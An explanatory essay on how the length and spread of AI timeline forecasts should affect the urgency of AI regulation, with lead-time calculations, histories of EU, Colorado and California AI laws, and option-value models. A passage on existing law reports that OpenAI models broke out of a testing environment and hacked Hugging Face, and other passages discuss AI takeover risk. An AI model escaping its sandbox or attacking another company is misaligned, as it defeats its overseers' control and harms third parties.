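# How the length and uncertainty of AI timelines should affect the urgency of regulation

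## What timelines are and why they matter for regulation

An AI timeline is an estimate of how long AI will take to reach a given level of capability or impact. In arguments about regulation, that level is usually transformative AI, which is AI powerful enough to change society as a whole, for example by doubling the pace of scientific progress. Timelines matter to lawmakers because rules take time to write and enforce, and a strict rule can have serious drawbacks if it takes effect decades before the AI it governs exists.

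People have two conflicting intuitions about how AI timelines should affect regulation. One is that a distant danger can wait. If transformative AI is thirty years away, a law passed today will probably address the wrong companies and the wrong technology, and legislators in twenty years will know far more than legislators do now. The other is that waiting is unsafe when the date is unknown, because nobody can say how long it will be fine to do nothing. People often confuse a long timeline with an uncertain one because "it may be decades off" and "nobody knows when" sound alike. But someone who has no idea whether transformative AI is two years away or sixty has little reason to relax, unlike someone who is quite sure it is forty years away.

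The meaning of "decades off" has also changed. In Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines* (spring 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses the AI policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that "long" timelines have become short. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a short timeline meant human-level AI in ten to twenty years, and people who held one argued that preparation should start at once because it is slow. A long timeline meant no sign of human-level AI for thirty years, if it came this century at all, and people who held one thought it was too early to work on controlling it. Many defenders of long timelines now expect human-level AI in ten to twenty years. Anyone who still concludes from a "long" timeline that it is too early to act is therefore relying on an estimate that people once used to argue for starting at once.

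### How to read a timeline

Forecasters express a timeline for transformative AI as a probability distribution over arrival dates, with more probability on the years they think likelier. The median is the date with half the probability on each side. The 80% interval runs from the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival to the date by which that chance reaches 90%, so even a forecaster with perfect judgement should expect the arrival date to fall outside it one time in five. Nearly all of these distributions are skewed to the right, because transformative AI cannot arrive before today but could take a century. The probability bunches in the near years and trails off in a long tail, which puts the median later than the peak.

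Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, as it stood when Ord wrote, shows why a single date misleads. Kokotajlo is known for very short timelines and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The forecast was for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord points out that a listener who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five, when the forecaster sees a 10% chance of less than one year and a 10% chance of more than twenty-five.

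Ord also sorts the same forecast by American presidential term. Kokotajlo's numbers put 28% of the probability in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. On those odds, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

Ord's own distribution is broader still. It forecasts when AI will be able to take over the world if its goals diverge from those of its makers, and will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord gives a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years, with about a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives within five years. On this distribution, the world might change completely in a few years, but ten to twenty years is more likely than a few. Ord suspects that a fair amount of the public disagreement over timelines comes from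 people describing different parts of the same distribution.

Ord thinks everyone should adopt a broad range of timelines, but he rejects the idea of waiting for certainty. The case for so much breadth rests mainly on disagreement among experts. Well-informed people differ by decades, and a narrow forecast gives almost no weight to the chance that the other side is closer to the truth. That seems right, but a forecast that blends expert opinions becomes outdated when those opinions change, and some of them changed a lot in 2026.

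### How forecasts have moved

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have generally moved earlier since 2020. That year, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation a human-level system might need and when developers could afford it, which produced a forecast centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on that forecast, reports that by early 2026 the dates under discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, the average expected wait for human-level AI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years.

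*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) is a good marker for the long end of informed opinion. In April 2025 Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, gave a median of about 20 years, or roughly 2045, for the full automation of remote work. Erdil noted that most people in the world would find even this aggressive. Erdil placed the forecast between that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years, and those of economists such as William Nordhaus, who allowed for more than a hundred years.

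Individual forecasters have revised their timelines in both directions. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

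Forecasts then shortened sharply. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even the low end of that range is higher than the 28% Kokotajlo gave in the spring for nearly the same milestone, and his deadline was a year later, in January 2029.

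The main cause was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then extended several trends forward. A straight-line projection of "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, put the arrival of the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. A projection of the speed-ups that staff report for their own work put it in mid-2028, and the group's full model, fitted to the 1.7 figure, put it in February 2027. The estimates roughly agree, but much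 of the underlying data describes one company, so an error in that data would move several of them together.

Other forecasters also took the report as evidence for shorter timelines. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, called it a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner. Ord's median of 2038 predates the report.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) offers some evidence on how much to trust people who revise their forecasts this often. In October the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than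 most of the forecasting panel, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

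This record should make a government wary of relying on consensus forecasts that suggest it has extra time. But eighteen months of surprises on tests and revenue cannot refute a distribution whose median is twelve years away. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### The long view in late 2026

The best remaining case for long timelines rests on that gap between what AI can do and what it has changed. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this case in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 lecture. He accepts that capabilities are improving rapidly and that AI may matter as much as the industrial revolution did. But capability is only the first step. Companies must then turn it into products, early users must learn what the products are good for, and organisations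 must rebuild themselves around the technology. The last stage takes decades, and Narayanan thinks it has barely begun even in software engineering.

Narayanan compares AI to electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, which did not work. The gains came when they understood that power could now go wherever they wanted it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line, with new training, hiring practices and labour laws. That took 40 years. Narayanan allows one exception, which is that a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, could make future impacts unlike past ones.

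A second dispute is about whether that break is close. The economist Karthik Tadepalli replied to the November forecasts within two weeks in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), pointing out that METR measured only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually argue that the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything depends on outside factors, such as collecting data in other fields, and the METR findings have no bearing on that step. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

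Tadepalli also doubts the size of the speed-up. Attributing nearly all of Anthropic's acceleration to AI's help with research labour requires assuming that each researcher works about seven times faster. By Tadepalli's calculation, such a company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its own staff about a similar trade. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of team headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months, which Tadepalli estimates implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real tasks AI can finish reliably grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests would predict.

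These are serious objections to 2027 but weaker support for 2045. Someone could accept everything Tadepalli says and still expect superintelligence in 2029. OpenAI's figures are lower than the forecasts imply, but they show its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubling from 23% to 46% between March and October. Narayanan's argument does cover decades, but it concerns the reorganisation of work, which is a different milestone from the ones the AI Futures Project forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes the general point that people who give timelines may mean the time until AI gains a capability, has an effect in the physical world, or reaches a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer alter the outcome. A point of no return could come well before most workplaces look any different.

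### Urgency belongs to a rule

The useful quantity for a regulator is regulatory urgency, which is the expected loss from starting work on a given rule a year later. It depends on the timeline and on the rule's lead time, which is the time from starting work on the rule until it is enforced. This includes drafting, negotiation, passage, building an agency and any grace period before compliance is required. A rule with a lead time of six years can be urgent even when the danger is ten years away, because a four-year delay would use up the whole margin.

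Rules also differ in how much harm they do if they come too early. Light regulation means duties that barely slow development, such as disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. For example, OpenAI backs requiring AI developers to track and publicly report indicators of recursive self-improvement. Heavy regulation means duties that can slow or stop development, such as licensing, approval before release and caps on how fast capabilities grow. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Companies could in principle begin a pause voluntarily, but a binding agreement between states to hold back development would be about as heavy as regulation gets. As of November 2026, neither OpenAI's proposal nor Lifland and colleagues' was law.

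The two proposals, a reporting duty and a pause, both concern the moment when AI takes over AI research, but they differ in urgency. One legislature can enact a reporting duty, which asks companies for numbers that some of them already collect. If that moment turns out to be twenty years away, starting the reporting early loses little, while a pause that began now would hold back systems nowhere near the threshold. Negotiating an international agreement to pause could take many years, however, so that work may be urgent even for someone who thinks the pause itself is not.

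Other rules depend on different timelines. How soon displaced workers will need support depends on how fast firms reorganise, and Narayanan's estimate of decades may well be the right guide there. How soon developers' use of unreleased models will need oversight depends on how fast AI research is automated, so the November forecasts are directly relevant. Even for someone with a definite timeline, the urgency of AI regulation therefore depends on the rule.

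A long timeline affects which rules make sense, as well as when to introduce them. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automatic by 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, one of today's leading American companies very likely automates it first. By 2035 other companies may have overtaken them, and by 2045 China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. A statute written around today's American companies would therefore suit the 2045 world poorly. But some of the work that matters most on a long timeline is slow, so delaying it does harm. One of the essay's examples is building a strong AI safety research community in China, which would take years and be most valuable if Chinese developers are ahead.

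## How the spread of forecasts and the time a rule takes determine urgency

A rule comes too late if the AI it governs arrives before regulators can enforce it. The chance of that is easy to calculate from the forecast of when the AI will arrive and the rule's lead time.

Let F(t) be the forecast probability that transformative AI arrives within t years, and let L be the number of years between starting work on a rule and the rule taking effect. If a government starts work today, the probability that AI arrives before the rule takes effect is F(L). If it waits d years to start, that probability rises to F(d + L), so the delay adds F(d + L) − F(L).

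That difference is the probability that AI arrives between year L and year d + L. If AI comes sooner, the rule would be late even with a start today, and if it comes later, the rule would be in time even with the delay. A government deciding whether to wait five years before starting on a rule that takes four years therefore needs to know how likely transformative AI is to arrive between four and nine years from now. It can ignore the chance of transformative AI arriving next year or in 2060.

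The urgency of regulating is the difference when d is one year, multiplied by the harm the rule would prevent. A full calculation would also subtract the harm done by having the rule in force too early, which can be large for heavy regulation. The calculation also treats a late rule as worthless, although many rules would still do some good after AI arrived.

### A worked example

Suppose a rule takes four years and a government is considering a five-year delay. The table gives the chance that AI arrives before the rule under five invented forecasts. Four of them assume that AI, if it has not already arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year. With a 12-year median, that chance is about 5.6% a year. The other forecast is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a median of 12 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Someone who holds it is about 95% sure that AI will arrive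 between 9 and 15 years from now.

| Forecast | Median | Start now | Start in five years | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance | 30 years | 9% | 19% | 10 points |
| Constant yearly chance | 12 years | 21% | 41% | 20 points |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.5 years | 12 years | about 0% | 2% | 2 points |
| Constant yearly chance | 3 years | 60% | 88% | 27 points |
| Constant yearly chance | 1 year | 94% | nearly 100% | 6 points |

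(The last column comes from the unrounded figures.)

Two people can agree on a median of 12 years and still disagree by a factor of about nine on how much a five-year delay raises the chance of being unprepared. The delay barely raises it under a narrow forecast but doubles it under a broad one. Moving the broad forecast's median to 30 years only halves the increase, which is still well above the increase under the narrow 12-year forecast. In this example, the forecaster's certainty matters more than the median.

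But a narrow forecast can also make delay very risky. If the rule took ten years instead of four, the same bell curve would give a 9% chance of being unprepared if work started today and a 98% chance if it started five years later. Under the broad forecast with the same median, the chance would rise from 44% to 58%. Under a narrow forecast, delay adds little risk only if the rule would still be ready well before the forecast date.

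A constant yearly chance is a simplification, because most real forecasts peak a few years from now rather than immediately. Toby Ord's forecast, which has about the same median, can be used to check it. He gives roughly a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, 20% within five and 50% within twelve. Drawing straight lines between those points gives a 15% chance of being unprepared if work starts now and 37% if it starts five years later. Since the delay raises the chance by about 22 percentage points, the simplification does not seem to exaggerate the problem.

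Very short timelines make quick measures extremely urgent and slow ones much less so. In the bottom row of the table, where the median is one year, the delay raises the four-year rule's chance of coming too late by only 6 points, less than with a 30-year median. The effect of delay on this rule is largest at a median of a little over four years. It shrinks as timelines get shorter still, because the rule would almost certainly be late whenever work on it began. A four-year rule is too slow for a danger about a year away, but a faster measure could still arrive in time. A measure that takes six months would have a 29% chance of coming too late if work started now and a 65% chance if work started a year later, an increase of about 35 points. The same year's delay to the four-year rule would add 3 points.

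### How long AI laws have taken

The four-year lead time was hypothetical. Real lead times range from about one year to more than seven, and the European Union's AI Act has the longest.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, began a year later. The Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal. Since then, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

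The last of those years was a deliberate gap before anyone could impose a fine. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that providers of the most advanced models already had to notify the Commission of them and reduce their systemic risks, and that most of the relevant companies had signed a code of practice for doing so. The rules therefore had some effect during the gap. However, the Commission also needs enough staff to use its legal powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the projected staff and budget of the Commission's AI Office inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If that is right, the lead time in practice is longer than the legal timetable.

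Other parts of the Act are later still. The rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which could harm people's health, safety or basic rights, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the matching technical standards by August 2025, but they missed the date. Standards are voluntary, but companies rely on them to know what to do, and authorities to know what to check. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules. According to the law firm Cooley, the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The new dates in the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* are December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

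However, the European record also gives a reason to start early. The parts of the Act that matter most for transformative AI were not in the 2021 proposal. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, the Council added provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022, and Parliament added its own rules for models like those behind ChatGPT in June 2023. Those rules became enforceable three years and eight months after the Council's text. The Commission had begun with the wrong technology in mind, as people who prefer to wait would have predicted, but when the technology changed, legislators already had a draft they could amend. Nobody can know how long a new proposal would have taken, though the Commission would have had to draft it first.

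A signed law may never take effect, as happened in Colorado. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's broad AI law in May 2024, with a start date of 1 February 2026. Legislators could not agree on substantive changes, so they moved the start to 30 June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*. Weeks before that date, they repealed the law and replaced it with a narrower one. The replacement covers automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI may delay that start. Until 2030, the state's attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible.

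Reaching agreement on the replacement took two years, but passing it was quick. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), legislators introduced the bill on 1 May 2026 and Polis signed it on 14 May.

California got a law on frontier AI (the most powerful models) much faster, mainly by requiring less of developers. In *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, Lima-Strong (2025) traces the law to SB 1047, a stricter bill from February 2024. The original text of SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models for hazardous capabilities before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill. Its successor, SB 53, reached the legislature in January 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report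 serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill "very light-touch" and lists what its backers gave up to reduce opposition. They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to issue regulations updating which developers the law covers. So the legislature gained speed partly by giving up provisions that would have made the law stronger or easier to adapt.

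The next table shows how likely AI would be to arrive before a rule if a government started today and took as long as each of these lead times. It uses two of the invented forecasts from the worked example, both with a constant yearly chance of arrival.

| Rule | First step to start or enforcement | Lead time | AI first, 12-year median | AI first, 3-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 to January 2026 | 1.0 years | 6% | 21% |
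| Colorado's AI law, as replaced | May 2024 (signing) to January 2027 | 2.6 years | 14% | 45% |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2026 | 5.3 years | 26% | 71% |
| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 to December 2027 | 6.6 years | 32% | 78% |
| EU rules for high-risk systems in products | April 2021 to August 2028 | 7.3 years | 34% | 81% |

The table covers only a handful of cases, and it probably makes legislators look faster than they are. Each time is measured from a formal step, which excludes earlier preparation, and Colorado's is measured only from the governor's signature. The table also leaves out bills that failed. California took almost two years from SB 1047 to get any frontier law, and that law has no equivalent of the original bill's safety tests.

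Governments have some faster tools, and the fastest is existing law. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that four months later the state's attorney general sued OpenAI under a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. The suit required no new legislation. But such a lawsuit comes after the harm, so it suits dangers that first appear in survivable incidents, and filing one does not by itself change how a company tests its models.

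### Planning with a broad forecast

Most ministers will hear an expert say that transformative AI could come in two years or in thirty, and will have to decide how to respond without ever seeing a cumulative forecast. In his essay for Forethought, Ord describes two mistakes he considers all too common in the policy world.

One mistake is to treat uncertainty as permission to pick a date. If experts regard both 2028 and 2045 as credible, a minister who would rather not act can choose 2045 and claim expert support. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as though it won't because the experts also find that credible. In the worked example, a minister who takes a broad forecast with a 12-year median and plans for "about twelve years" has in effect replaced the broad distribution with the narrow one. The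 minister believes a five-year delay leaves a 2% chance of being unprepared, when the broad forecast implies 41%.

The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty is resolved. Ord accepts that waiting sometimes works, but expects this uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when only the most knee-jerk responses will still be possible. Governments may well learn useful things while they wait, but waiting is safe only if a clear signal comes at least L years, the rule's lead time, before the AI does. A year's warning might be enough for a disclosure law like SB 53, but something like the EU's high-risk rules would need six or seven.

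Ord instead wants governments to hedge by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its raw probability warrants, because that is when the world would be least prepared. He still wants slow work to continue. For example, a book needs about five years to have a real effect, but he forecasts only a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He used to think there was no time left to write another. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

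The same discount applies to statutes. A rule that takes five years to come into force keeps 80% of its value on Ord's forecast. If the yearly chance is constant, it keeps 31% with a three-year median and 3% with a one-year median. Someone persuaded by the November 2026 forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would therefore spend little effort on a new European-style act and a great deal on what an agency or an attorney general can do within months. Someone persuaded by Ord would want both. Even the first person has some reason to start slower work, in case the 2027 forecasts are wrong.

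### Whether effort aimed at short timelines achieves more

The calculation so far assumes that being unprepared is equally bad whenever AI arrives. But many people who work on AI safety argue that effort aimed at very short timelines achieves more, because fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of AI takeover is higher. In a research note, Forethought calls the expected impact of effort aimed at a given timeline "leverage", and doubts that short timelines clearly offer more of it.

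In this argument, the value of reducing the risk of an AI takeover is the size of the reduction multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Two contributors to the note estimated how good that future would be if AI research becomes fully automatic by 2027 and if it does so by 2035. One put it 29% higher in the 2035 case and the other 54% higher, in large part because a very small group is more likely to seize nearly all power in a sudden transition. By these estimates, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

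Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once would clear that bar. It is less convinced that funders would, because large sums are hard to spend well in a year or two. Over a decade, money grows, new organisations form and experienced researchers train others. For work on other problems, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, Forethought tentatively favours timelines of more than ten years. That work is useful only if humanity also avoids an AI takeover, and Forethought thinks humanity is more likely to avoid one if the transition comes later and more slowly.

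The numbers are weak because several of the inputs are what the contributors call "illegible guesses", and they admit that the same exercise on a different day could have ranked the short timeline first. It would be unwise to base a law on a 29% difference between such rough numbers. The structure of the argument is sounder, because the probability of each arrival date does need to be weighted by how much a rule would achieve if AI came then.

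Delaying a rule that takes four years to put in place by five years matters only if AI arrives between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. That window ends at Forethought's middle scenario and excludes 2027. The claim that effort matters most on very short timelines is therefore a reason to adopt quick measures now, but it has little bearing on whether slow ones can wait. A legislature also has less need to choose between the two than a philanthropist with one budget. It can pass a reporting duty and begin a longer statute in the same session, although committee time and political goodwill are limited.

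### The cost of false alarms

Critics doubt an assumption behind all of this, that starting early won't affect whether people listen later. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, warns of a boy-who-cried-wolf situation when true artificial general intelligence arrives. He adds that melodrama about it distracts from present harms such as cybercrime and misinformation, and has made governments covet the technology. Ord, who is far more worried about AI, shares part of the concern. He expects some people to treat the whole subject as discredited when 2027 passes, because so many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction. He thinks people who warned of catastrophe may have lost much of their influence by 2035.

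Volcanologists have dealt with this problem for longer. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reviews research that partly supports the critics, since repeated false alarms can make people less willing to act on a warning. But missed eruptions also severely damage trust. Officials evacuated the area around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière in 1976–77 and no eruption followed, yet the decision was later judged to have been right. The failures to warn before the eruptions of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 drew lasting criticism. Compliance falls most when the public takes an alert as a yes-or-no prediction, and being open about uncertainty can preserve credibility even when forecasts are imperfect.

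Good policy also produces some false alarms. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* treats a warning system as a rule that combines the probability of a hazard with the losses from each pairing of warning and outcome. If evacuating the town near Ord's volcano would cost $1 million, and an eruption with everyone at home would cost $20 million, then at a 20% chance of eruption, staying put has an expected cost of $4 million. The mayor should therefore evacuate, even though four in five such evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary. The mayor may still hesitate, because officials who issue warnings fear for their own credibility and face different stakes from the people they protect.

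A government can tolerate more false alarms when each one does less harm. If transformative AI turns out to be thirty years away, California's developers will have published some documents that mattered less than expected. A cap on how fast AI capabilities may grow would have held back useful technology for decades, and the public could reasonably hold that against whoever proposed the next cap. The risk of a false alarm is therefore a strong objection to heavy regulation that a government defends by naming a year, but a much weaker objection to light regulation.

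Four years without arrival also would not discredit a regulator's estimate of a 21% chance of arrival in that time, because the estimate implied a 79% chance that nothing would happen. If the yearly chance is constant, the chance of arrival in the next four years is still 21%. If nobody knows the yearly chance, the quiet years are some evidence that it is low, and the regulator should relax a little.

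Headlines rarely include the odds attached to a forecast. Ord remarks that most people take a named year as the point from which they may complain that the event has not happened. Careful wording will only partly solve this, so it helps if the case for a rule does not depend on a forecast. OpenAI's models have already broken into another company, for example, so the case for a duty to report serious incidents does not depend on a prediction about 2027 or 2045.

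## What is learned by waiting, and what waiting can cost

A government that puts off a rule will know more when it decides. Economists call this gain the option value of waiting, and it arises when an early decision is hard to undo. A company that builds a factory this year cannot reverse that decision if demand collapses next year, so it should require more than a small expected profit before it commits. *Metis AI* (2026) traces the general result to Dixit and Pindyck, who showed in 1994 that an irreversible choice with an uncertain outcome should meet a higher threshold if it could be delayed.

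People who want to delay AI regulation apply this to laws, which can be hard to repeal. Winter and Bullock (2026) warn in *Radical Optionality* that regulatory regimes can be harder and more costly to change than one might expect. Some rules are easier to reverse, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded in January 2025, as a Hoover Institution paper recounts.

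But harms can be irreversible too, and then the same reasoning favours acting early. Arrow and Fisher argued in 1974, writing about the environment, that when a decision cannot be undone, keeping the ability to choose differently later has a value of its own. A government loses that ability when it lets an irreversible harm happen, as it does when it passes a law it cannot repeal. On the same trade-off in climate economics, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action.

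In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A long timeline allows more years for study, but those years ease the dilemma only if they teach something about AI systems that do not exist yet.

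### A two-period example

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much a distant danger weakens the case for acting now. Suppose a legislature can pass a rule on a technology today or at its next opportunity, some years away. The technology is dangerous with probability p, and it arrives before the next opportunity with probability q. The rule costs c whenever the legislature passes it, and it prevents a loss of D if the technology is dangerous. By the next opportunity, everyone will know whether the technology is dangerous.

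Passing the rule today costs c whatever happens. If the legislature waits, there is a probability of pq that a dangerous technology arrives first and causes the loss D. There is also a probability of p(1 − q) that the technology turns out to be dangerous but has not arrived, in which case the legislature passes the rule then and pays c. The expected cost of waiting is therefore pqD + p(1 − q)c, and acting now is better when

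pqD > c(1 − p(1 − q)).

If the chance of danger is 10% and a rule costs 1, acting now is better only if the loss exceeds 46 when q is 0.2, or 451 when q is 0.02. These values of q are roughly how much a five-year delay raised the chance of being unprepared under the broad and narrow 12-year forecasts, respectively, in the previous section.

The case for acting now is weaker when the danger is remote, but a large potential loss can still justify it. If a reporting duty cost a total of $10 million, the higher threshold would be a loss of about $4.5 billion, which a bad cyberattack could exceed. A licensing system that cost $10 billion by holding back useful products would have to prevent a loss of $4.5 trillion. This comparison slightly overstates the case for the reporting duty, because reports alone are unlikely to prevent the whole loss.

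The example also assumes that the cost of an early rule cannot be recovered. Suppose instead that, if the legislature learns in time that the technology is harmless, it repeals the rule and recovers some of the cost.

| Share of the cost recovered by repeal | Loss needed if q = 0.2 | Loss needed if q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 451 |
| Half | 28 | about 230 |
| All | 10 | 10 |

If repealing a rule recovers its whole cost, waiting has no option value. The case for the rule then depends only on whether the expected loss from a dangerous technology exceeds the rule's cost, not on how near the danger is.

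The thresholds also fall when the legislature would learn less by waiting, just as they do when a rule is easy to repeal. If it has only an even chance of learning the truth by waiting, the thresholds for an irreversible rule fall to 28 and about 230. If it would learn nothing, both fall to 10, because it would face the same gamble later. A long timeline is therefore a good reason to wait only if the early rule would do lasting damage and the legislature would learn something useful in the extra years.

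### Learning as time passes

How fast a society should adopt a risky technology depends partly on how it learns about the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy whose many sectors all start with an old technology and can each switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it is going to, the disaster strikes at a random time, with the same chance each year until it happens. Each year without a disaster is therefore mild evidence that none is coming.

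A disaster does damage in every sector that uses the new technology, and the damage outweighs the technology's benefits. Some sectors can switch back to the old technology, but the rest cannot. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, on the assumption that a more capable tool does more harm when people misuse it.

Consider a sector that both technologies suit equally well. Let O and N be the quality of the old and new technologies, which determines how much the sector produces with each. A planner who weighs output against damage should switch the sector when

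N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the chance that it strikes in a given year if so, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Their product is the yearly risk of getting stuck. The bracket is the present value of what a stuck sector loses: the output it could have had from the old technology, plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. The damage is δ times N, the discount rate is ρ, and the two technologies grow at rates g_O and g_N.

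As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so more sectors should switch to it, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption should be slow at first and speed up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

Faster technological growth can call for slower adoption. The growth rate g_N appears in the last denominator, so a small increase can greatly raise the damage from being stuck. With a 4% discount rate, the present value of damage is about 71 times its first-year amount if the damage grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay gives up little of their total value.

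Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that a disaster will happen, an average wait of 20 years if it does, and even odds that a sector gets stuck. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth does not delay adoption over short periods, when the faster technology's growing lead matters more. With the same numbers, the formula implies that the faster technology should start to spread after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18, but that the slower one should be more widely adopted from a little after year 20.

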